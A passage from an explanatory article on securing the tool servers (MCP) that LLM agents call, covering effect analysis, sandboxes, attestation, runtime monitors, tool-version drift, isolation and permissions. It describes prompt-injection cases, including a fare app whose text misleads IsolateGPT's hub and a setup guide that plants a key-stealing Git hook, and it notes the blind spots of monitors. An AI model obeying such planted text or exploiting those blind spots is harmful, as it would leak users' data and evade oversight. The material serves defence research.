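No choice of limit would catch the file access, because the check covers only the two currency codes that go in and the number that comes out, and these are all as expected. A contract could say "this tool reads no files", but the host could not test that claim from the result.

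*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) gives a useful scale for how strongly constraints are enforced in programs that call language models. A constraint may exist only as text in a prompt, ordinary code may check it, or the program may withhold the capability needed to violate it. Ordinary code can check the 2% rule, but it can't enforce "reads no files", so the host has to run the rate service without access to the files.

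## Can a tool be checked before use and kept from changing afterwards?

Inspecting the rate service's code can show whether it reads files, which its results can't reveal. If no path through the code opens a file, the host can rule out file reads before the first call, provided that the service runs the same code that was inspected.

### Listing a tool's effects

Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, presented a design for this at the EuroMLSys workshop in April 2026. Their design starts with static analysis, which examines code without running it. The analyser follows every possible execution path through a tool and records the tool's effects, which are its interactions with the outside world, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. The analyser is deterministic and, unlike DCIChecker, uses no language model.

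The analyser has to describe effects in terms that a policy can use. The low-level operating-system request `write` is too general, because it can save a file, send data over the network or pass data to another program. Most tools use higher-level functions from a few popular libraries, so the design relies on labels attached to those functions, such as "writes a file". If a tool makes a low-level request directly, the analyser should reject it or assume a very broad effect.

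The output is a short summary called a synopsis. For the `write_file` tool that collects metrics without disclosing it, the synopsis has three lines:

```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

Here `fs` stands for the file system and `net` for the network. The third line shows the metrics collection but not how much data leaves the machine. The line would be the same if the tool sent the whole content instead of just its length.

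The host receives the synopsis when it connects to the server and checks it against a policy before each call. The example policy in the Brown paper normally allows network writes but forbids them when the session involves sensitive data. The host therefore accepts the metrics for an open-source project but blocks the call for a proprietary one.

### Small sandboxes inside the tool

The synopsis shows that `write_file` writes files but not which ones, because the caller supplies the path only when calling the tool. An analysis that covers every possible path has to include the possibility that the tool overwrites the user's shell settings. The host would then have to block every write, including the ones the user wants.

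Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each effect in its own small sandbox. For example, the developer replaces the standard file-writing function with a version that also takes the policy for that call as an argument. The write fails if the path lies outside the permitted folder. A single sandbox around the whole server would be too coarse, because the server may handle requests from several users with different policies at once.

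The host has no reason to trust code from the developers who add these sandboxes. They might forget a sandbox or give it the wrong policy, so a second analysis verifies that no effect happens outside a sandbox and that no instruction could alter the policy on its way from the host to the sandbox. The host rejects any call with an unprotected effect unless its policy explicitly allows that effect.

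A call to `write_file` then goes as follows:

1. The developer wraps the file write in a sandbox, runs both analyses and produces the synopsis.
2. The server sends the synopsis to the host, with evidence that it is running the analysed code.
3. The model requests the tool, and the host compares the effects in the synopsis with its policy.
4. If the policy allows them, the host adds a rule for this call, such as "write only in the workspace folder".
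5. The sandbox compares the actual path with the rule and either writes the file or returns an error.

The analysis would show the rate service's unnecessary file access as an extra line in the synopsis, but it would not detect the incorrect rate of 11.0, because returning a wrong number is not an effect.

### Six recorded sessions

Adam and colleagues built a prototype for tool servers written in the Rust programming language. They recorded sessions in which small Claude models used a real server for software developers, then replayed the sessions under four kinds of protection. There were three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one:

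- The agent saves a password-like key in the project folder and edits the user's shell settings. In the harmful version, it guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- The agent edits code with `write_file`. In the harmful version, the code is proprietary and the tool reports metrics.
- The agent copies a settings file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

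| Protection | Intended sessions allowed | Harmful sessions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked the edit the user had asked for to the shell settings but let the metrics through. Static analysis alone also blocked that edit because it couldn't determine where the tool would write.

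This is more a demonstration than a test, because the researchers chose the six sessions and supplied the right policy for each call. In real use, something would have to detect that the settings file contains a secret key before the agent publishes it. The researchers suggest that a language model could write the policies, but the protection would then depend on a model's judgment again.

Rust also makes the analysis unusually easy. Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, where an analyser would have to make more pessimistic assumptions and so reject more harmless tools. The analysis covers only the program itself, so it can't follow what happens inside a shell command, a database or a web service. The prototype can restrict a tool to certain internet domains, but on a permitted social media site it can't distinguish reading a post from publishing one.

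### Proving which code is running

A developer's analysis of a tool's code doesn't help if the server runs different code. For a local program, the host can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the checked version. But a remote server could report the expected hash whatever code it was running.

Remote attestation makes such a report harder to fake by having the processor produce it. The server runs in a trusted execution environment, a region of the machine that the processor isolates even from the operating system. The host sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that the server can't replay an old report. The processor signs the nonce together with a hash of the code and configuration loaded at the start, using a key that the host can trace back to the manufacturer. The host then checks the signature, the nonce and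 the hash.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the isolation technology, an up-to-date list of approved hashes and trust in the hardware manufacturer's attestation system. The hash also describes the program as it started, so it doesn't change if the rate service later downloads and runs a plug-in.

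Attestation covers the compiled program, but the analyser reads source code, so someone must also verify that the program was compiled from that source. One way to do this is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the source and get an identical file. The Brown prototype consists of the analyser, the sandbox library and a modified client, so its experiment did not test attestation.

### Why no checker is always right

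Better engineering could reduce the number of harmless tools that an analyser rejects, but it can't bring the number to zero without letting some harmful tools through. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) shows this with an argument based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program.

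Suppose somebody had a perfect checker that could read any tool's code and always determine whether the tool might perform some forbidden effect, such as deleting the user's invoices. Take any program M and any input x, and write this tool:

```python
def tool(request):
    simulate(M, x)       # ignores the request
    delete_invoices()    # reached only if M halts
```

The deletion comes after the simulation, so

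**the tool can delete the invoices ⇔ M halts on x**

If a perfect checker existed, running it on this tool would reveal whether M halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists. The argument applies to any programming language that can simulate an arbitrary program, which includes all the usual ones, and to any policy that forbids at least one effect the tool can attempt.

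The theorem still allows a checker that makes mistakes in only one direction. A checker is sound if it never approves a tool that could perform the forbidden effect, and complete if it never rejects a tool that couldn't. David and colleagues note that an analysis can be sound by overestimating what a tool might do. Such an analysis would reject the tool above because its code contains a call to `delete_invoices()`, even if M runs forever and the call never happens.

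Useful tools can also fail in this way. Suppose the rate service includes a logging library that can write files, but a setting keeps logging off. If the analyser can't establish that the setting never changes, it has to report a possible file write, and a policy of "no file writes" would exclude a harmless service.

### Checking each effect as it happens

A host can also check each of a tool's effects immediately before it happens, instead of predicting the tool's behaviour. With the tool above, a monitor would let the simulation run and block the deletion if the program ever reached it.

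David and colleagues prove that this works under a stated condition. Their contracts govern an agent's effects on the world by specifying which targets are in scope, which effects are allowed or forbidden, how much of a budget remains and where declared data may go. The monitor keeps a list of the effects so far. The list starts empty, and the monitor adds an effect only if the contract permits it given everything already on the list, so the list never breaks a rule. The proof makes no assumption about the model, which could be confused or under an attacker's control.

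The theorem applies only if the monitor receives a correct description of every effect covered by the contract before the effect happens. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption. A tool that installs its own code in the operating system's kernel, for example, could violate it by acting without going through the monitor. They therefore require any tool an agent acquires while working to run in a sandbox that the tool can't bypass.

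The monitor also has to observe the tool's actions in enough detail. If a tool encrypts its web traffic, a monitor in the operating system can detect which server the tool contacts but not whether the tool is reading or posting data. The theorem does not cover the contents of permitted messages. For example, the rate service could put an account number in an ordinary request to its market data source, and the monitor would record only a permitted connection.

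Blocking an effect at the last moment can leave a task half done, because the earlier effects have already happened. If a policy blocks the assistant from recording a payment it has just made, the money is gone but the books don't show it. Adam and colleagues suggest grouping calls into transactions that either complete or have no effect. That could work for files, but it would be difficult for a bank transfer.

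### Approved tools keep changing

An approval applies to a tool as it was when it was approved. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways in which a tool can change afterwards. The publisher can replace the description but keep the name, or replace the code but keep the name and description. A library that the code uses can change, or the server's address can begin pointing to a different machine.

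In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed in meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. This figure probably overstates the danger, because it counts any rewording of a server's description, and 36.4% had changed their descriptions. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

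The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the study couldn't count changes to the tools themselves. Reviews also go out of date quickly, since at least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published.

### Pinning and schema hashes

Version pinning keeps the host on one exact release until somebody approves another. For a local server, the host can store a hash of the package and of every dependency, and refuse to start anything that doesn't match. This prevents silent changes to the code but delays fixes. A user who had pinned the reference Git server to its September 2025 release would have missed the security fixes in December.

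A schema hash is a fingerprint of the tool's definition. The host stores it when the user approves the tool, recomputes it whenever the server lists its tools, and asks for approval again if the two hashes differ. *ETDI* (2025) adds the publisher's digital signature to the definition, its version number and its list of required permissions. A signature proves where a release came from, but *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee anything about what the code does with data.

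Asking for approval of every change soon becomes tiresome. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compares rules for when to require new approval on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers over 21 months.

| When the host asks again | Requests for approval | What it accepts without asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | Changes to code alone |
| Any change to the input format | 1,197 | The above, and new descriptions |
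| The new format may allow something the old one didn't | 645 | The above, and tighter input formats |
| Calls in the old format might fail | 617 | Changes to code or descriptions, and 412 wider input formats |

Ameur and colleagues propose the third rule. They illustrate it with Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's machine. One release added a `shell` argument that let the agent choose which program interprets its commands. All old calls still worked, so the release would have passed a compatibility check, but a policy written for one interpreter no longer determined what could run.

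The 645 requests come to about 17 per server, compared with 51 for the strictest rule. But the proposed rule ignores changes to the descriptions the model uses to choose its tools.

Most software doesn't apply even the loosest of these rules. At the end of September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients and scanners, including VS Code and Claude Code. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for new approval when a tool's input format became wider.

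All four rules check only the definition, so they miss a server that changes its behaviour while keeping its definition identical. In a staged test, this attack succeeded against every rule.

### When a waiting call changes its meaning

A tool can also change between the model's request and its execution, for example while the user is deciding whether to approve the call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reports a case in GitHub's own MCP server. Its tool for creating a repository has an optional `private` argument. Leaving it out creates a private repository in version 1.4 but a public one in version 1.3. If the model writes a request without `private` for version 1.4, and the operator returns to version 1.3 before the request runs, it publishes the user's code.

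*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) uses the term "version rollback" for a server returning to an older release to bring back known flaws. A rollback done as ordinary maintenance can also cause harm. Suppose the bill-paying assistant's payment service has an optional currency argument, which defaults to dollars in the new version and to the supplier's currency, euros, in the old one. After a rollback, a waiting request to pay 1,100 with no currency given would become a payment of 1,100 euros, or 1,210 dollars.

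Comparing schema hashes would not always reveal a change in a tool's behavior. Two releases of the reference Git server had the same relevant definition, but the older one created a file in response to a request that the newer one rejected.

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each request to the program for which the model wrote it:

1. When the model forms a request, the host stores the definition that the model saw and a signed record of the exact program and configuration behind it.
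2. The host can also record one successor, but only if there is evidence that the successor would handle this particular request within the approved limits.
3. The request goes to the original program as long as that program is available. The successor can take over only after the original has been retired and no earlier call has an uncertain outcome.
4. Immediately before the effect, a final check confirms that the program and configuration match the record.

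If neither program is available, the request fails and the model has to make a new one, with new approval if the host requires it. Waiting until uncertain outcomes are resolved reduces the risk of a double payment.

The evidence for a successor comes from its source code. An expert first writes a profile for one function, which specifies the code structures and arguments that the analysis can handle. A program then uses the profile to compute S, the effects that the successor might have for this request. If A is the set of effects that it would actually have and C is the set that the approval allows, the successor qualifies if

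**A ⊆ S ⊆ C**

The program checks that S ⊆ C. Whether the analysis has caught everything (A ⊆ S) depends on whether the expert's profile is right.

Kim and Kang replaced version 1.4 of the GitHub server with version 1.3, then compared four policies on requests written for version 1.4. Three requests explicitly asked for a private repository, and three left out the privacy argument.

| Policy | Explicitly private requests completed | Requests that became public | New approvals needed |
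| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact pinning | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
| Reject the other release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 |
| Accept the other release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 |

Exact pinning was just as safe but needed three more approvals. The more elaborate system could be worth using for a company with thousands of waiting requests, but probably not for one firm's invoices.

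Four profiles, each for a different server, needed no adjustment for 29 of 32 official releases. The other three releases had reorganised code, so the system referred them to a person. Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes in behaviour, and each profile covers a single function, so the result doesn't show how much work an ordinary collection of tools would need. The checks added less than a millisecond on one machine and about 10 milliseconds across three cloud machines. With 32 simultaneous requests, throughput on the cloud machines fell to 63% of the unprotected system's.

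### A remote service with closed code

The host can verify a payment server's identity and limit which of its tools the agent may call, even when the service's code is closed. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that does this for Google's Gmail server. The agent can search messages and write drafts, but the host refuses a request to delete everything, even if the server offers a tool for it. Metere acknowledges that an approved server can still misbehave when the agent calls a permitted tool.

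*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests a public log of tool definitions that lets servers add entries but not remove them. The log would make it harder for a server to show different definitions to different customers. It is only a proposal so far, and it would record tools' definitions but not their code.

| What the host wants to know | Local program with open code | Closed remote service | Closed remote service with attestation |
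| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the definition changed? | Compare hashes | Compare hashes | Compare hashes |
| Has the program changed? | Compare hashes | No way to tell | Compare attested hashes, for code loaded at the start |
| What effects could it have? | Analyse the code | No way to tell | Rely on a trusted auditor who has read the code |
| Is the exchange rate correct? | Compare with another source | Compare with another source | Compare with another source |

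Testing can't fill the gaps in the third column, because a remote service can pass every test and change a minute later, or behave differently for the tester than for other customers.

Attestation needs the operator's cooperation, and the hash of a secret program shows only that the program hasn't changed. An auditor could examine the code in confidence and publish its hash with a synopsis, but the evidence would cover only the program the auditor had examined. If that program passes the payment to another of the bank's systems, the host can't verify what that system does with it. The host can only limit what it sends and check what comes back.

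## Does running each service in isolation stop a fault from spreading?

Isolation limits what a service can reach, whatever its code does, so it can contain even a service that nobody has checked. A fault can still spread through any route left open, including the service's output. For example, a rate service in its own sandbox can't overwrite an invoice, but if it returns the wrong rate, the payment will be wrong too.

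A host can run the whole agent in one sandbox, including the model and all the local services, or give each service its own sandbox. The bill-paying assistant's sandbox might contain the invoice folder and the key to the payment service, but none of the user's other files.

| What the rate service tries to do | One wall around the agent | A wall around each service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the user's private letters | Fails | Fails |
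| Send an invoice to a stranger | A monitor at the wall can stop it | Fails, because it has no invoice |
| Read the payment service's key | Succeeds | Fails |
| Overwrite an invoice | Succeeds, at least inside the wall | Fails |
| Return a rate of 11.0 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The outer wall protects the user's machine and the outside world from the agent. Only the inner walls protect the services from each other.

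### One wall around the whole agent

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes a system that runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. A monitor on the host machine checks the three channels out of the virtual machine, which carry files in the working folder, network traffic and the user's terminal session. The monitor sees only file operations and network requests, so it works the same way whether they come from a tool call, a shell command or a script the agent has just written. If a local rate service opened a connection without reporting it to the interpreter, the monitor would still detect it.

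Kairos gives three guarantees about confinement:

- Every effect on the outside world passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees hold even if the model and every local tool are hostile, but they rest on three assumptions. The three channels must be the only ways out. The host, the isolation layer and the monitor must work correctly. The company that provides the model must not collude with an attacker, because the monitor lets traffic to a hosted model through. Running the model inside the virtual machine removes this assumption. The guarantees don't cover escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels, attacks on availability, or harm done by the text of the agent's answer alone.

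Confinement gives the monitor control over every effect. A policy written by the operator blocks any effect that its rules forbid. It releases another effect only if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. An "oracle", which can be a person or a separate language model, decides the remaining cases.

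The monitor can often postpone that decision while the agent carries on. It can apply a file change to a temporary copy of the folder, or hold back a network request and give the agent a stand-in reply. In one example, a setup guide from the internet instructs the agent to install a script that Git will run before each commit. The policy isn't enough to determine whether the script is harmless, so the monitor keeps the change in a temporary copy. When the agent makes a commit, the script tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, and the policy blocks it. The oracle discards the script because of that attempt.

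The temporary copy protects the user's files but not the other services that use it. If the rate service overwrites an invoice, the real folder stays as it was until the monitor releases the change. But the file service works from the temporary copy, so it immediately reads the wrong amount.

Calculated values are also a problem for this policy. The monitor can't trace how the model calculated a number, so it accepts a value only if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The correct payment of 1,100 dollars appears in neither the invoice nor the rate. If the operator set the policy to check amounts, every correct payment in a foreign currency would probably go to the oracle.

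Hempel and colleagues tested these decisions on three benchmarks in which planted instructions try to redirect the agent.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, without and with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, 629 attacks | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, 560 attacks on open-ended tasks | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, 389 attacks that a model rewrites to get past the defence | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

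A stricter version, which refused everything the policy couldn't approve, stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, and the oracle lets the system complete enough ordinary tasks to be usable.

The table measures how well Kairos makes decisions, but it doesn't test isolation. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected the monitor to the simulated calls instead of running a virtual machine. The agents were GPT-4.1 and older models, and current ones may follow fewer planted instructions even without protection. The 8.8% is more likely too low than too high, because the attacker could observe only whether each attempt had worked.

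### A model and a sandbox for every app

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) presents an early design that isolates each service. It borrows the idea from web browsers and phones, which keep websites and apps in separate processes. The system has a central hub and a "spoke" for each app. Each spoke contains the app and has its own language model and memory. The operating system restricts what each spoke's process can do, and the app can contact only its own internet domain.

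Spokes never communicate directly. If the bill-paying assistant used IsolateGPT, it might get an exchange rate like this:

1. The hub's planner, a language model, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the installed apps. It picks the payment app as the main one and starts its spoke.
2. The payment spoke's model finds that it needs an exchange rate and asks the hub for that function. It doesn't learn which app will supply it.
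3. The hub sends back the format for the request and the format of the expected reply.
4. The payment spoke fills in the request. The hub asks for the user's consent and passes it to the rate spoke.
5. The rate spoke's reply returns the same way, again with the user's consent.

Ordinary code, without a language model, passes these messages on and drops any that don't fit the format. Users can grant some permissions for a session or permanently to be asked fewer questions, but not for irreversible actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

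Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a request for the user's permission, always with a warning, and the user's answer determined whether the attack was stopped. The researchers assumed that users would refuse, which is optimistic for people who click through several such requests a day.

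Two smaller tests are closer to ordinary misspecification because none of the apps was malicious. In one, a travel app's description vaguely requested any personal information on record. Without isolation, the model gave the travel app information about the user's heart surgery, which the user had mentioned to a medical app, whereas IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing it. In the other test, a fiction-writing app had instructions to be imaginative and a diagnosis app had instructions to be factual. The shared model answered a question about fatigue with a mixture of story and diagnosis, while IsolateGPT ran only the diagnosis app.

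IsolateGPT also passed its designers' test with QuickRide and MetroHail, two fare apps that ACE's designers later reused. QuickRide included an instruction for the model to add 10 dollars to MetroHail's fare. The instruction reached only QuickRide's own model, and the user received both fares unchanged.

### How QuickRide got past the hub

Li and colleagues, who designed ACE, used the same two apps to break the public version of IsolateGPT in three ways. They left the sandboxes intact and used only text that QuickRide was allowed to supply.

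| QuickRide's text | What the hub's model was doing when it read the text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An output claiming that all fare apps are a front for drug dealing | Choosing the next step | The task stopped before MetroHail ran, and the user saw a vague technical error |
| An output with instructions to misreport MetroHail's fare | Putting the fares together | The user saw an inflated fare for MetroHail |
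| A description with instructions to leave out MetroHail | Choosing the apps | The user saw only QuickRide's fare |

The operating system kept the two apps' processes apart throughout. But a language model in the hub read QuickRide's description when it planned the task and QuickRide's raw output when it decided what to do next, and nothing checked either text first. QuickRide could therefore influence the model's decisions about whether to call MetroHail and what to report about it, without reaching MetroHail's process.

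In the attack on the fare, the QuickRide app's output contained an instruction to repeat a text word for word, and QuickRide's own model repeated it to the hub. Giving each service its own model therefore protects the hub only if that model does not pass on such instructions.

An accidental fault can stop the task in the same way the attack did. Suppose the rate service is down for maintenance and returns "All currency services are suspended today", meaning only its own. A model in the hub could reasonably give up even if a second rate service was working, so the first service would have made the second unavailable to the task without any direct contact between them.

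Closing every channel between services would stop a fault from spreading, but then the services couldn't work together. In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that crossing a boundary is not unsafe in itself. They give each interface a contract that limits the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass through it. Only a transfer that exceeds those limits violates isolation. A fare that QuickRide reports as a number stays within the limits, but text from QuickRide that determines whether MetroHail runs has gained authority it should not have.

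How a system handles the data passed between services matters as much as isolating them. ACE's rule that a fare must be a number keeps out instructions from QuickRide, but it would still let through an incorrect rate of 11.0.

### A clean copy for every call

Isolation also doesn't erase the data a service has already received. Local servers usually keep running for a whole session, so a service can carry data from one call into the next.

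*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* demonstrates the problem using a tool that reads scanned documents. The tool sends each scan to an outside text-recognition service, `ocr.example`, which is allowed to receive invoices but not salary data. During an earlier call, the tool keeps a copy of a salary sheet. When the firm later has an invoice scanned, the tool adds the salary sheet to the request. A filter that checks only addresses lets the request through because the destination is permitted. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a security program from Meta, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed this leak in all three trials under each of its seven configurations.

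The proposed remedy, germline execution, controls what data the code receives each time it runs. The host starts the tool once in a process called the germline, which loads the program but never receives user data. For each call, the host groups the possible recipients, including the agent itself, by what they may see, and makes one disposable copy of the germline for each group.

Suppose one call includes both the invoice and the salary sheet. The agent may see both, but `ocr.example` may see only the invoice. The call then runs as follows:

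1. The first copy receives the invoice and an empty item in place of the salary sheet. A trusted program called the broker delivers its request to `ocr.example` and records the reply.
2. The second copy receives both documents. It makes the same request, but the broker doesn't deliver it. If the request matches the first copy's, the broker hands over the recorded reply. If it differs, the copy gets a placeholder, and the broker notes the mismatch.
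3. The second copy returns its result to the agent. The host has by then destroyed the first copy, and it now destroys the second.

A copy that can reach `ocr.example` never holds the salary sheet, so it cannot leak it. The same applies to a tool whose cache bug mixes up two customers' documents.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee is a form of non-interference, the property that ACE's designers left to future work. For any destination d that the tool has declared,

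**requests delivered to d = F(m, X, s, t, R)**

where F depends only on the tool's code, and the five inputs are:

- m, public details such as the function's name and arguments
- X, the contents of the items that d may see
- s, the state that earlier calls saved for recipients with the same clearance
- t, a fixed clock and random seed
- R, the replies that this copy may receive

The salary sheet isn't on the list, so changing it can't change what `ocr.example` receives. If the tool has its own source of randomness, changing the sheet can't change the probabilities of what `ocr.example` receives either. The researchers prove this for any code, given all six assumptions below except the fourth, about the clock and randomness, which they need only for evidence against a tool.

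| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confinement | A copy can communicate only through the broker. Copies run one at a time, and each ends completely before the next starts. The timing of requests lies outside the claim. | A copy breaks out of its sandbox |
| Data-free germline | The original process depends only on the release and predates any user data. Before each copy, the broker checks it for extra threads, open connections and shared memory. | The start-up code can read a folder that contains salaries |
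| Trusted base | The kernel, the broker, the labels and the signature check are correct, and requests go only to the named destination | Somebody labels the salary sheet as public |
| Controlled clock and randomness | Every copy in a call gets the same time and the same random numbers | The tool reads the processor's own cycle counter |
| Public metadata | Function names, arguments, item names and labels contain no secrets | A file is called `dismissal-of-j-smith.pdf` |
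| Labelled replies | The system treats a destination's reply as containing anything that destination may see | The destination returns data it was never allowed to have |

The proof limits what information a request carries but doesn't cover whether anybody wants the request. A command to delete every invoice would pass because it contains no secrets, and so would a payment of 11,000 dollars.

### Tying a leak to a release

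A mismatch between two copies might mean that the tool tried to leak the salary sheet, or it might come from saved state. To find out which, the broker reruns the tool offline with the first copy's saved state, clock, random seed and recorded replies, adding only the salary sheet. As a control, it also repeats the first copy's run exactly. If the requests change every time the sheet is present and never in the control, the sheet must be the cause, provided the tool has no uncontrolled source of randomness.

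The resulting record, called a witness, includes the hash of the exact release. Anyone with that release and the documents can repeat the test, so the publisher can't easily blame a different version. The record proves that the code violates the rule, even though the leak never happened.

The system can gather evidence against a tool only if some copy held the forbidden document during the call. If a tool tries to carry over a salary sheet from an earlier call, the later copy starts without any data from that call and makes a normal request. This prevents the leak but produces no evidence against the tool.

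### Tests of germline execution

The researchers wrote 52 releases with hidden malicious code and ran 51 attack cases three times each. They planted random strings in the protected documents and counted a leak whenever a string reached a recipient that wasn't allowed to see it.

| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
| --- | --- |
| Signature check only | 114 (74.5%) |
| The above, with labels on the tool's outputs | 108 (70.6%) |
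| The above, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The above, with a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One clean copy per call, holding all the call's data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

Starting each call with a clean memory stopped most of the leaks that got past the limits on files and destinations. Using separate copies for recipients with different clearances stopped the remaining nine. Germline execution also stopped 91 attacks generated by a language model, including 20 that used permitted destinations. The researchers built or commissioned all of these attacks, so the absence of remaining leaks supports the proof but shows little about how common tools that leak in these ways are.

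Four unmodified official MCP servers gave the same outputs as before in 780 calls, apart from the current time. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, between 2 and 28 times faster than starting the tool afresh. A call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds, barely faster than a fresh start. In the researchers' ordinary workload, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy, but a firm with many clearance levels would need more copies.

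### What isolation costs

Starting a clean process takes little time compared with running extra models. IsolateGPT slowed three-quarters of test queries by less than 30%, but 42 of the 103 queries used no app. Queries in which several apps worked together took 49 seconds instead of 25, and a sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much. Nearly all the extra time in the multi-app queries went on planning and memory look-ups in the hub and the spokes. The tests also started every spoke from scratch, which a system in regular use could avoid. Newer models are faster and cheaper, so these figures are out of date, but each spoke would still have to do its own planning.

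Kairos makes most decisions without an additional model. Its monitor adds about 2 milliseconds to a file operation and 1 millisecond to a network request. Holding effects back disrupts the agent's work more, because later steps may depend on them. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the agent kept 90% of its usual success rate under attack after continuing past one held effect, but only 62% after two or more.

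A service that starts clean for every call also loses data it needs from earlier calls. Suppose the payment service runs locally and rejects duplicates by checking a list of paid invoices that it keeps in memory. Under germline execution, each copy would start with an empty list, so the service could pay the same invoice twice. The developer can avoid this by changing the tool to save the list through the broker, which keeps separate state for each level of clearance. But someone first has to notice that the tool relies on data in memory.

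Remote services cause a different problem, because the host can't copy a program that runs on somebody else's computer. Germline execution therefore has to treat a remote service's reply as if it contained everything the service was ever allowed to see. In one test, this rule stopped a well-behaved remote tool from publishing anything, whereas a system that labelled each call separately allowed two of the tool's three posts.

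Isolation can also block the cooperation that a user installed the services for. Separate folders for the reference Git server and the filesystem server would have prevented the attack in which the Git server created a repository and the filesystem server wrote commands into its settings. But a programmer who installs both usually wants the filesystem server to edit the code and the Git server to record the changes, so both need the same folder. The host has to let them share the code while blocking the filesystem server's access to Git's settings.

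## How do permissions limit what a faulty service can reach?

A container separates a service from the others only as much as its permissions restrict it. If the host runs the rate service in a container but attaches the user's whole home folder with write access, the service can read every private letter and overwrite every invoice in it. Somebody has to decide which folders, network addresses and credentials each service can use, and the host has to enforce that decision.

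### What MCP servers use and what they inherit

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 applications from MCP Market, a public directory, for calls to security-sensitive functions.

| Resource | Typical use | Applications with such calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Sending a web request | 1,438 (56%) |
| Operating system | Starting another program | 1,237 (48%) |
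| Files | Reading or writing a document | 613 (24%) |
| Memory | Loading a low-level library | 25 (1%) |

They conclude that MCP applications often run with excessive privileges. These counts don't show that by themselves, because a service that fetches exchange rates has to use the network. The excess is easier to see in the applications that don't use a resource. The scan found no file access in 1,949 of them (76%), yet any of these that runs on the user's machine without a sandbox can open all the user's files. (The scan skipped third-party libraries, so some of the 1,949 probably do use files.)

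The study also reports that obscure applications make far more risky calls than popular ones, attributing 1,837 calls to applications with at most ten stars on GitHub. But its totals for the different popularity groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications studied, so 1,837 is almost certainly the number of obscure applications. On that reading, popular applications were more likely to use both operating-system functions and files. Among the 57 applications with more than 1,000 stars, 93% used operating-system functions and 67% used files, compared with 45% and 20% of those with at most ten stars. A popular application is likely to need more access, so its permissions deserve at least as much attention as an obscure one's.

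Since 2025, the rules for remote servers have changed a lot and those for local servers much less. The Model Context Protocol's current guidance recommends that hosts start local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges and add more only when the user grants them. It doesn't require this, so a local server started in the ordinary way still runs with all the user's permissions.

### AgentBound starts from nothing

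AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026, reverses that default. It uses manifests modeled on Android's, which list the permissions each app may need.

Suppose the rate service has a second tool, `save_report`, which writes a table of past rates to a reports folder. Its manifest might look like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Fetches exchange rates and saves rate reports",
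  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"
  ]
}
```

The capabilities come from a fixed vocabulary that also covers environment variables, running commands, the camera, the clipboard and so on. They are deliberately general, because the developer can't know what the user's folders are called. The rest happens when the host starts the server:

1. The host asks the user to make each capability specific. "Write files" becomes "write in the reports folder", and "use the network" becomes one web address.
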